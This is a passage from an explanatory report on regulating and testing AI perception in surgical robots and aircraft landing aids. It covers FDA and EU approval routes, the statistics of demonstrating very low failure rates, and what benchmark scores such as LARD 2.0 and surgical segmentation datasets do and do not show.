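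IEC 80601-2-77 extends the general standard to surgical robots and covers hazards such as unintended arm movement. It sets no accuracy requirement for recognising anatomy, a separate problem that can lead a robot to move its arm accurately to the wrong duct.

IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not binding requirements. It describes a device's degree of autonomy through four functions, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. The clipping robot that Gyenes and colleagues built generated the options and executed most of each one, while a person selected and monitored them. SRT-H performed all four functions itself. Separating the functions helps show where a device depends on perception, since a wrong label can corrupt both the plan and the check on the plan. The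 IEC report does not specify how accurate the perception should be. Lee and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on technical metrics and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

### What the FDA has cleared learned perception to do

Two recent clearances show how this works in practice. The FDA publishes a summary of each one, written by the maker.

The first clearance is for ScoPilot, a Maestro feature that moves the camera to follow the tip of an instrument the surgeon has chosen. A learned model finds the tip in the video. In the summary for K242323 (FDA, 2025), Moon Surgical named as predicates an earlier Maestro without the feature and Autolap, an older camera holder. Autolap also followed instruments, but it found them with an algorithm that the summary describes as computer vision. The FDA accepted the learned tracker as substantially equivalent.

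Moon trained and tuned the model by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back a different part of the data to check the result. It then tested the model on separate videos that included instrument brands absent from training. The measures were average precision and average recall, which reflect how many detections were correct and how many of the real tips the model detected. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet Moon's specification. This is stricter than requiring only the average to meet it, especially with a small test set, which widens the interval and pushes its lower end down. Moon also tested delays, corrupted video and the emergency stop, and ran human factors and cadaver tests.

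The summary leaves out the specification, the scores and the number of videos, so readers can learn that the model passed but not how often it fails to track the instrument.

The second clearance, K253984, is for Instrument Exit Point, a feature of Medtronic's Touch Surgery Aide. It processes video from the company's Hugo surgical robot at about 10 frames per second. When one of three supported instruments leaves the picture, the feature marks where the instrument was last visible. This could help a surgeon avoid burning tissue with an instrument out of view. The feature only provides information, and the marker disappears after a while so that surgeons do not rely on it too much.

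Its predicate, HyperSnap, estimates the oxygen level in tissue and displays it beside the normal video. According to the summary from the FDA (2026), both devices are real-time visualisation tools that use AI to give the surgeon extra information, and their differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. But the makers had to train their networks for unrelated tasks, so HyperSnap's record would be little evidence of how well Instrument Exit Point finds a pair of forceps. That evidence has to come from the new device's own tests.

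Those tests measured how quickly the software detected an exit, how many exits it missed, how many false alarms it gave and how accurately it placed the marker. The company also ran studies on tissue models and in mock operating rooms. The software met criteria set in advance, but again the summary does not give the figures. The Hugo robot had gone through its own 510(k) in December 2025, and the FDA (2025) entry for it lists a clinical trial, but the summary for the AI feature does not report one.

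Both features recognise instruments, which come in known shapes and colours, rather than anatomy. If ScoPilot follows the wrong instrument, the surgeon sees the wrong part of the abdomen and can take over. The FDA has also authorised AI that recognises tissue, including GI Genius, which since 2021 has helped doctors spot possible signs of colon cancer, but GI Genius leaves the decision and the action to the doctor. These authorisations therefore provide little precedent for a network whose output decides where a robot cuts.

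Lee and colleagues warn about "predicate creep", in which a series of small, individually reasonable comparisons leads to a device far more complex than the first one. They also ask whether a device without machine learning should serve as the predicate for one that has it. The ScoPilot clearance shows that the FDA will accept such a predicate, at least for a camera holder.

### Changing a model after clearance

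A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a learned model, that could mean a new submission after each important round of retraining. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. Such plans are available in all three routes, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

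Moon Surgical obtained FDA authorisation for a predetermined change control plan for ScoPilot in June 2025. The FDA (2025) summary lists two permitted changes. Moon may retrain the model on new data so that it recognises existing types of instrument more accurately and across more brands. It may also add one new type, the cautery hook. Each new version must go through the same tests as the original and meet equivalent performance requirements, and a Moon employee must install it. The model does not learn during surgery. Instrument Exit Point has no such plan, so its maker would have to check each change against the ordinary rules.

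According to epocrates' *AI surgical robots are coming, but regulation isn't ready* (2026), researchers at King's College London argue that regulators authorise an AI device as it exists at the time, which does not suit systems that keep learning afterwards. Change control plans partly answer this criticism, because they work for changes the maker can describe in advance. It would be much harder to write one for a robot that adapted to each surgeon.

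The FDA has finalized its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), but its broader guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. The draft covers the whole life of a model and what a maker should submit about it, including its data, its performance and how users interact with it. It also gives an example of a "model card", a short standard description of a model, which would help supply the figures missing from the summaries above if makers filled it in with actual results.

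*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the FDA had moved this guidance document from its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 to its top list for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will be a recommendation, as FDA guidance generally is.

The top list also includes guidance for surgical robots, which the FDA published as a 50-page draft in September. The draft covers delays, control of instrument position, software, clinical data and training, among other topics (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The FDA discussed autonomy separately at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026.

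An FDA discussion paper on generative AI, published in August, may better indicate where the agency is heading. It proposes assessing devices on two scales, how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. These are close to EASA's two scales for aircraft, authority and severity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the proposal. However, the FDA paper is only a request for comments, and a surgical robot might not count as generative AI.

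### Europe: one assessment under two laws

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the maker of a device above the lowest risk class generally has to satisfy a notified body rather than a central EU agency. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. It examines the maker's quality system and technical documents, including a clinical evaluation, which is the maker's assessment of the evidence that the device works and is safe in patients. Software has to perform reliably and repeatably, and the maker has to keep collecting evidence once the device is on sale. The MDR has no specific requirements for learned models.

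The MDR's classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III, and surgical robots commonly fall in IIb. Autonomy could raise the class here too, because one rule puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the patient is managed, as in a closed-loop system. A robot that identified the duct and then clipped it might fit that description, although identifying anatomy is not quite the same as diagnosis.

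The public can see less of this evidence in the European Union than in the United States. Makers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for class III and implantable devices, but not for an ordinary class IIb robot. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a review of ten surgical robots on the European or American market, notes that little is known about the clinical evaluation behind such devices.

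The EU's AI Act adds the requirements for learned models that the MDR lacks. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. A perception model that guides a robot's instruments would meet both conditions. Its maker will have to show that the training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, keep automatic logs, design for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which the Act does not specify.

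These duties were due to begin in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to surgical robots, which count as high-risk because of product law. A robot model already on the market by then will be exempt until its maker significantly changes the design.

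The notified body that assesses the robot under the MDR will check the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure, so the maker will not need a second certificate and can combine the paperwork. The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. If a model keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the maker specified in the first assessment do not require another assessment.

This arrangement could change before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law.

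### Benefit and risk instead of a failure limit

Neither the FDA nor the MDR sets a general limit on how often a device may fail. Whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks depends on the disease, the alternatives and how well surgeons already perform.

An aviation-style limit would make little sense in surgery. By the low estimate, 0.15% of gallbladder removals cause a major bile duct injury, or 1.5 × 10⁻³ injuries per hour if each operation takes about an hour. Aviation regulators would probably classify such an injury as hazardous and limit it to 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the rate for human surgeons is about 15,000 times the limit. A robot ten times safer would still far exceed the limit, but rejecting it would leave patients worse off.

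A target near the human injury rate could also be checked in a large clinical study, unlike aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. But a maker does not know in advance exactly what figure will be good enough. Guzman and colleagues point out that digital surgery has no standard, clinically meaningful performance measures, and that a system can score well on technical measures without improving patient outcomes. For a duct finder, the maker would first have to agree with the regulator whether to count mislabelled images, wrong clips that the surgeon stopped in time, or injured patients.

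## Statistical theory: how much testing a failure rate demands

Once a maker and a regulator have agreed on what counts as a failure, they can calculate how much testing it would take to show that failures are rare enough. The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

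$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that the system's failure rate is actually below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what engineers knew about the system beforehand.

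Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one in a billion flight hours, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years. The limit for a major failure condition, one in 100,000 hours, would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which ten aircraft could fly in about 3.4 years. For a network that makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 in 10,000 images.

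A perfect score in a small experiment does not rule out a high failure rate. SRT-H succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in its test, but the upper limit on its failure rate is still 31% by the exact formula.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the required testing would rise from 300,000 hours to about 470,000. That assumes the engineers do not change the system. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. If engineers retrain a network to fix one error, its weights change and it may start to misread images it used to get right, so strictly they should restart the count of test hours.

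### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about safety-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running the system until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. If the system processes ten inputs a second, the probability of failure on each input can be no higher than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

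Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not make the required testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real program, whose failure probability per input had fallen to 0.08% after six fixes. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required failure rate, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because the usual calculation assumes that separately written programs fail independently, and proving this would take as much testing as demonstrating the failure rate directly. In an experiment Butler and Finelli cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently.

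Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a clean run implies about the future. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million, must more or less believe that claim before the test begins.

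A good development process can't easily justify such a belief. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, that the next one will too. That leaves an 8% doubt, which is far too much for a level A system. They did not conclude that the one-in-a-billion requirement was meaningless. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, even that rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

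IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. DO-178C requires a rigorous process instead of a failure rate, but that is not enough for a perception network, because someone still has to show how many images it misreads.

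### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference, the main reply to the 1993 papers, starts from the premise that assessors need prior evidence and aims to use it without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly do. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets our engineering goal". The calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that statement.

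Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked this out for self-driving cars. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. After n failure-free trials, the lowest confidence in the claim that fits these beliefs is

$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

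The least favourable case is one where a good system only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the claim, because those two are the hardest to tell apart by testing. Solving for n gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, but one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

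The same formula gives these figures for aviation, again with a goal 100 times stricter than the claim:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | 3/n rule | 90% prior confidence | 10% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 75,000 hours | 520,000 hours |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 750 million hours | 5.2 billion hours |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required testing by a factor of four, which could make the first claim practical to test but leaves the second impractical. A company that could run 100,000 flight hours of testing would need about 88% prior confidence to support the first claim. For the second, it would need 95% prior confidence, the same level it was trying to demonstrate, because 100,000 hours would add almost no evidence.

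The dispute is therefore about where the prior confidence could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest relatively simple safety channels that use no machine learning and engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a learned system correct in the same way. Their method may therefore be more useful for an aircraft with a trustworthy conventional backup than for the network itself. Littlewood and Strigini's objection still applies to a network on its own.

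Another reply is to require less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that when an aircraft type is certified, the authority needs confidence only in the first six months of operation by a small fleet, for which about 1,000 test flights might be enough. Experience from those six months would then support operating a larger fleet for the next six. However, the argument depends on some prior confidence that the software contains no faults. Such confidence is plausible for a short, simple program but not for a vision network, which will almost certainly misread an image eventually.

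Confidence also carries over poorly to new conditions. In a numerical example for self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 200 failure-free scenarios in a new operating context. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises confidence only from 84% to 90%, and adding more would raise it very little. Similarly, a landing aid's good record at one group of airports would probably add only limited confidence in its use at new ones.

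### Images are not independent trials

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but successive video frames are not independent. A landing aid that processes ten frames a second will process about 820 between 6,000 m and 280 m from the runway, all showing the same runway in the same light through the same lens. If low sun causes the network to make an error in one frame, it will probably cause an error in the next.

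A test set of 10,000 frames could therefore come from only 12 approaches. Statisticians adjust for such clusters with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames from the same approach. For 10,000 frames without an error, this gives roughly:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent images | Upper limit on the error rate |
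|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1,090 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, makes the limit nine times higher. Salako and Muhammad (2025) also warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that small departures from independence can change an assessment significantly.

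When test results may be correlated, more failure-free tests can reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also suspects that the test results might be correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the claim first rises and then falls. After enough tests, even a system that met its goal should have failed a few times, so a perfect record suggests that the tests are too easy or that the checks are missing failures. A few isolated failures would have reduced that suspicion.

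Engineers also have to convert a rate per image into a rate per landing, and the result depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose a network misreads 3 images in 10,000. If the errors are independent, about 22% of approaches will contain at least one bad frame, but ten bad frames in a row will practically never happen. Software that averages over successive frames could then remove most of the danger. If the errors cluster completely, so that the frames in an approach are either all wrong or all right, only 3 approaches in 10,000 are affected, but averaging does not help.

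The aviation limits are per flight hour, so they need converting to limits per landing. If each flight lasts two hours and has one landing, a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours allows one in 50,000 landings. The network with clustered errors would fail at 15 times the allowed rate, and demonstrating the required rate would take about 150,000 landings without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also suggest stating the requirement per flight, since flight control failures are most likely to cause harm at take-off and landing.

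In surgery, the natural unit for a trial is the patient. The experiment by Gyenes and colleagues produced 36 correct clips on six artificial gallbladders. If the clips were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 8% per clip. If a mislabelled duct would make every clip on it wrong, there were only six trials, and the upper limit would be 39%.

The records also need enough detail to separate missed hazards from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The paper also notes that after an intervention, no one can observe what would have happened without it. If a surgeon stops the robot before a cut, the patient's good outcome does not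 show whether the robot was about to cut the wrong duct. Someone has to reconstruct that from the video, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

### How large a surgical trial would have to be

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because the human activity it would replace is quite prone to failure. An illustrative rate of major bile duct injury for human surgeons is 0.3%, towards the upper end of the range given earlier.

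Suppose an autonomous robot halves this to 0.15%, and researchers assign patients at random to the robot or to ordinary surgery. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the trial's power) and a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of patients in each arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With p₁ = 0.003 and p₂ = 0.0015, this comes to about 15,600 patients per arm. The researchers would expect about 47 injuries in one arm and 23 in the other, so the result would depend on about 70 injured patients. If the ordinary injury rate were 0.15%, they would need about 31,300 patients per arm.

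The smaller trial would enrol about as many patients as have their gallbladders removed in the United States in 15 days. It would be very large for a surgical trial, but feasible in principle. In practice, no hospital would let an autonomous robot operate on thousands of patients before smaller studies had shown that it was reasonably safe.

Showing only that the robot is no worse than surgeons is not necessarily easier. If the true injury rate is 0.3% for both, ruling out a rate of 0.45% for the robot would take about 20,800 patients per arm. A trial without a comparison group could be much smaller, since 1,000 operations without an injury would put the upper limit on the robot's injury rate at 0.3%. However, a robot that halved the injury rate to 0.15% would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury.

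The result would also apply only to one version of the robot, working with surgeons who could stop it. A trial would take years, and a predetermined change control plan might allow the maker to retrain the network during that time, but injuries counted before the change would then be weak evidence about rare errors in the new version.

### Generalisation bounds

EASA's objective LM-04 requires generalisation bounds, which are theorems from learning theory that limit how much worse a model can do on new images. EASA (2020) called such a guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. Because code coverage and traceability are of little use for a trained network, the agency needs another link between the development data and operation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, uses these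 guarantees together with run-time monitoring in the aircraft's safety assessment.

One of the simplest bounds applies when training has to choose among H possible networks. With probability 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

$$\text{true error}\le\text{measured error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where n is the number of independent images. If engineers finish a network and then test it on 10,000 fresh images, H is 1, and the gap at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points. The 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit when there are no errors, because it uses that fact and the general bound does not.

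When the error rate is measured on the training images, the bound has to cover every network that training could have produced, because the engineers chose this one for doing well on those images. A small vision network with a million weights of 8 bits each has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 5.5 million. With 110,000 training images, roughly the size of LARD 2.0, the gap is about 5, so the bound only limits the network's true error rate to 500 percentage points above the measured one. This is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 28 billion independent images.

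Tighter bounds are possible because a trained network is often simpler than its number of weights suggests. If engineers could compress this network to 10,000 bits, using a scheme they had fixed before training, the bound on the gap would shrink to about 18 percentage points. That bound is informative, but still hundreds of times too loose for an error rate of a few in 10,000.

EASA's MLEAP project tried several bounds on aviation tasks, including collision avoidance for drones and inspection of aircraft for damage. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, found that the bounds could be precise for moderately sized networks but were "inconclusive" for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights even predicted better generalisation for networks that generalised worse. The project recommends adding statistical tests, simulation and error analysis, so an applicant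 with a deep vision network would probably have to meet LM-04 mainly through a large independent test set.

That test set loses some of its value each time engineers use it to choose between models, a risk that Cima and colleagues also raise. If they test 100 finished networks on the same 10,000 images and keep one that makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate rises from 3 to about 7.6 in 10,000. If they use the results to redesign the next network, even the higher limit no longer holds.

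All these bounds also assume that images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. If engineers tested a landing aid only in clear weather, 10,000 images without an error put no limit on its error rate in fog.

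## Image benchmarks: what test-set scores show

Theory cannot yet guarantee how a deep vision network will generalise, so the case for certifying one depends largely on its test results. A benchmark is a shared set of labelled images with an agreed way of scoring a model's predictions. Researchers designed these scores to rank models against each other, and a highly ranked model can still make errors that would endanger an aircraft or a patient.

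### How a good score can hide a dangerous error

A runway detector draws boxes. The usual way to judge a box is its intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes cover:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, which is generous. A perfect box moved sideways by a third of its width still has an IoU of 0.5. Near the runway threshold, where the runway is about 140 pixels wide in LARD 2.0's images, a box could be off by about 47 pixels and still count as correct, although it would cut off one of the runway's two nearest corners.

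The overall score is usually average precision. The software ranks all the boxes by the network's confidence and works down the list, tracking what share of the boxes so far are correct (precision) and what share of the runways it has found (recall). Average precision is the average of precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages again over object types or IoU thresholds. A wrong box doesn't lower the score if it ranks below all the correct ones. An aircraft, however, has to use a fixed confidence cut-off, and every wrong box above it goes on to the next stage.

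The natural measure of error for runway corners is the distance in pixels between the predicted corner and the true one. Valentin and colleagues trained a model to find these corners with a median error of 1.91 pixels, which they consider typically acceptable for calculating the aircraft's position. The mean error was higher, at 4.39 pixels, because the runway was heavily hidden or partly out of frame in some images.

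An average in pixels also mixes errors with very different consequences. Suppose a computer judged distance only from the width of a 45 m runway in LARD 2.0's images, and the network made the runway two pixels too wide:

| True distance | Runway width in the image | Error in estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 1,390 m |
| 3,000 m | 13 pixels | 390 m |
| 1,000 m | 40 pixels | 48 m |
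| 280 m | 143 pixels | 4 m |

Pixel errors from different cameras are not comparable either. The camera simulated in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) has about eight times as many pixels per degree as LARD 2.0's, so a two-pixel error is an angle about eight times smaller than in LARD 2.0.

Surgical networks often label every pixel of an image, a task known as segmentation. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct region to 1 for a perfect match:

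$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Researchers usually average the Dice score over all the types of tissue and instrument. With 12 types, a network that never found the cystic duct could still average 0.80 if it scored 0.87 on the other 11. Missing a strip along the edge of the duct also lowers the score by the same amount as missing a hole of equal area in the middle, although the edge matters more to a robot with 0.75 mm to spare on either side of its clip.

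*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its network detected bleeding in 98% of the frames that contained it, but its median Dice score for outlining the blood was 0.69. The typical error in tracking points on the instruments was 4.28 pixels, counting only points where the network's confidence was above 0.6. Smoke, electrical arcing and pooled blood lowered that confidence, so the error figure could leave out many of the hardest cases.

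### LARD 2.0: runways in good weather

LARD 2.0 tests the network that draws the box, the first in the landing pipeline. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept 260 with good enough satellite imagery, which had about 980 runways. For each runway they chose 30 random camera positions, ten in each of three distance bands. They rendered the view from each position with three satellite-map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). About 110,000 images remained after they discarded faulty ones, such as those with the camera below ground or the runway markings missing.

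They trained two versions of YOLOv8, a fast object detector. One learned to find only runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD. The other also learned to find runways for which it was slightly outside. These are their average precision scores at an IoU of 0.5, on airports absent from training:

| Runways that count as correct | Trained inside the ODD only | Trained slightly outside as well |
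|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| Inside or slightly outside | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Inside, plus whichever others give the best score | 0.965 | 0.969 |

The second model's score rises from 0.870 to 0.969 without any change to its boxes. Under the first rule, finding a runway slightly outside the ODD counts as a mistake. The third rule, which Bougacha and colleagues propose for comparing models, uses whichever set of labels gives the model the highest score, chosen after the model has made its predictions. This makes sense for research, but an applicant for certification would have to set the rule before the test.

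The first model's average precision falls from 0.967 to 0.812 if a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.75. The model also produced 80,002 boxes for 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes were duplicates or marked something other than a labelled runway. Average precision stayed high, presumably because most of these extra boxes had low confidence scores.

The scores also don't show whether the model can pick the right runway. The ODD allows a sideways deviation of 3°, or about 314 m at a distance of 6,000 m. An aircraft lined up with one runway can therefore also be inside the ODD of a parallel runway 300 m away. The detector scores higher on the benchmark if it finds both, but the landing system must follow the one the crew is cleared to use.

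Because every test airport was new to the models, the 0.967 score includes any loss of accuracy at unfamiliar airports. To measure the effect of unfamiliar imagery, Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven models of a later version, YOLOv11, on different combinations of the five image sources. The model trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources. A model trained on either Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain, did fairly well on images from the other. The model trained on all five sources had the best average score.

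An engineer who had trained and tested only on X-Plane images would have seen a good score and missed the problem. A good score across all five sources could hide a similar problem, since they all show clear weather through a virtual camera with a clean lens. The original LARD included some real landing footage, but the LARD 2.0 experiments test only on rendered images, so they do not measure how much performance drops on real ones.

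In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on simulator images plus a few real ones and reported accurate detection. They also tested the detectors on night images, which their real data lacked, and found that a method for adapting the model to new conditions helped.

In *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025), a network trained only on synthetic images of a satellite misplaced its key points by an average of 193 pixels on a harder set of images lit by a sun lamp. A comparison network that had trained on images from that set misplaced them by 83 pixels. These numbers don't carry over to runways, which are a different problem, but they are a good reason to require real landing images in a certification test.

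### Surgical anatomy: many frames, few patients

Surgical benchmarks use real video, but often from very few patients. *ATLAS* (2026), which introduces a new anatomy benchmark covering several kinds of operation, gives the sizes of the first three datasets below:

| Dataset | Labelled images | Operations | Hospitals | What the labels show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CholecSeg8k | 8,080 | 17 | 1 | 12 types of anatomy and instrument |
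| Dresden | 13,195 | 32 | 1 | 11 types of anatomy, usually one per image |
| Endoscapes-Seg50 | 493 | 50 | 1 | 5 types of anatomy, plus instruments |
| SAGES challenge | 18,000 | 1,000 | 54 | Whether the dissection is adequate |

CholecSeg8k has about 475 images per patient. If a network's errors depended entirely on the patient, the upper limit on its error rate would still be 16% after a perfect score on all 8,080 images. Endoscapes labels the cystic duct and cystic artery but not the common bile duct, so it cannot be used to measure directly how often a network confuses the two ducts.

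Foundation models, which learn general visual features from huge collections of images before training on a particular task, have not closed the gap in anatomy. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) compares several with their main weights frozen, so that only a small final part learns the new task. Of five trained without labels, the best reached a Dice score of 0.80 on CholecSeg8k but only 0.41 on the Dresden images, which come from bowel surgery. Retraining all the weights might raise these scores. Both are averages over many structures, so neither measures how well the models find the cystic duct.

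*CasCVS-Net* (2026) reports a separate score for two rare structures that it describes as the safety-critical bottleneck: the hepatocystic triangle (the area where the surgeon looks for the duct and artery) and the cystic plate (the surface of the liver behind the gallbladder). A separate score like this is more useful to a regulator than an average that includes the liver.

Instruments are easier because they have hard edges and known shapes. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a general vision model from Meta, separated instruments from background with an IoU of 92%. Telling instruments apart is harder. *Toward Mask Annotation-Free Surgical Instrument Segmentation from Endoscopic Images* (2026) tested SAM 3, a Meta model that finds objects from a text description. SAM 3 missed many instruments at the normal confidence threshold. At a lower threshold,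 it found more of them but confused their types.

Smoke affects some tasks more than others. *LapaFM* (2026), which describes a foundation model for keyhole surgery, added artificial smoke to test images and then used the model to remove it. Instrument segmentation recovered almost completely, with Dice scores of about 0.94. Polyp classification recovered only partly, probably because the cleaned images had lost fine detail. Identifying a thin duct under fat may be more like polyp classification, but the experiment did not test this.

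General-purpose models that handle both images and text do much worse. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 17 such models, none given any surgical training, on 376,602 samples from 11 surgical datasets. The best model scored 22.7% at locating instruments. Three models graded the safety of gallbladder dissections with 71.2% accuracy, the same score as always giving the most common grade, and their agreement with the experts was no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini scored 15.6% on the same task because it often marked safety criteria as met when the experts had not. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

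A robot also needs to locate where to act. In *SurgAM*, Song, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark where a surgeon would clip, suck away fluid or pull tissue aside. Its location score of 0.895 means the average miss was about a tenth of the image's diagonal. If the camera's view were 10 cm from corner to corner, the miss would be about 1 cm, twice the width of the duct in the clipping robot's trials. Only 231 of the 1,915 video clips showed clipping.

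Tests at new hospitals are often very small. *RobustSurg* (2025), which studies segmentation at hospitals absent from training, describes one dataset with just two gallbladder removals, one at each of two hospitals. A poor score could therefore be due to the hospital's camera or to the patient's anatomy.

### When the experts disagree

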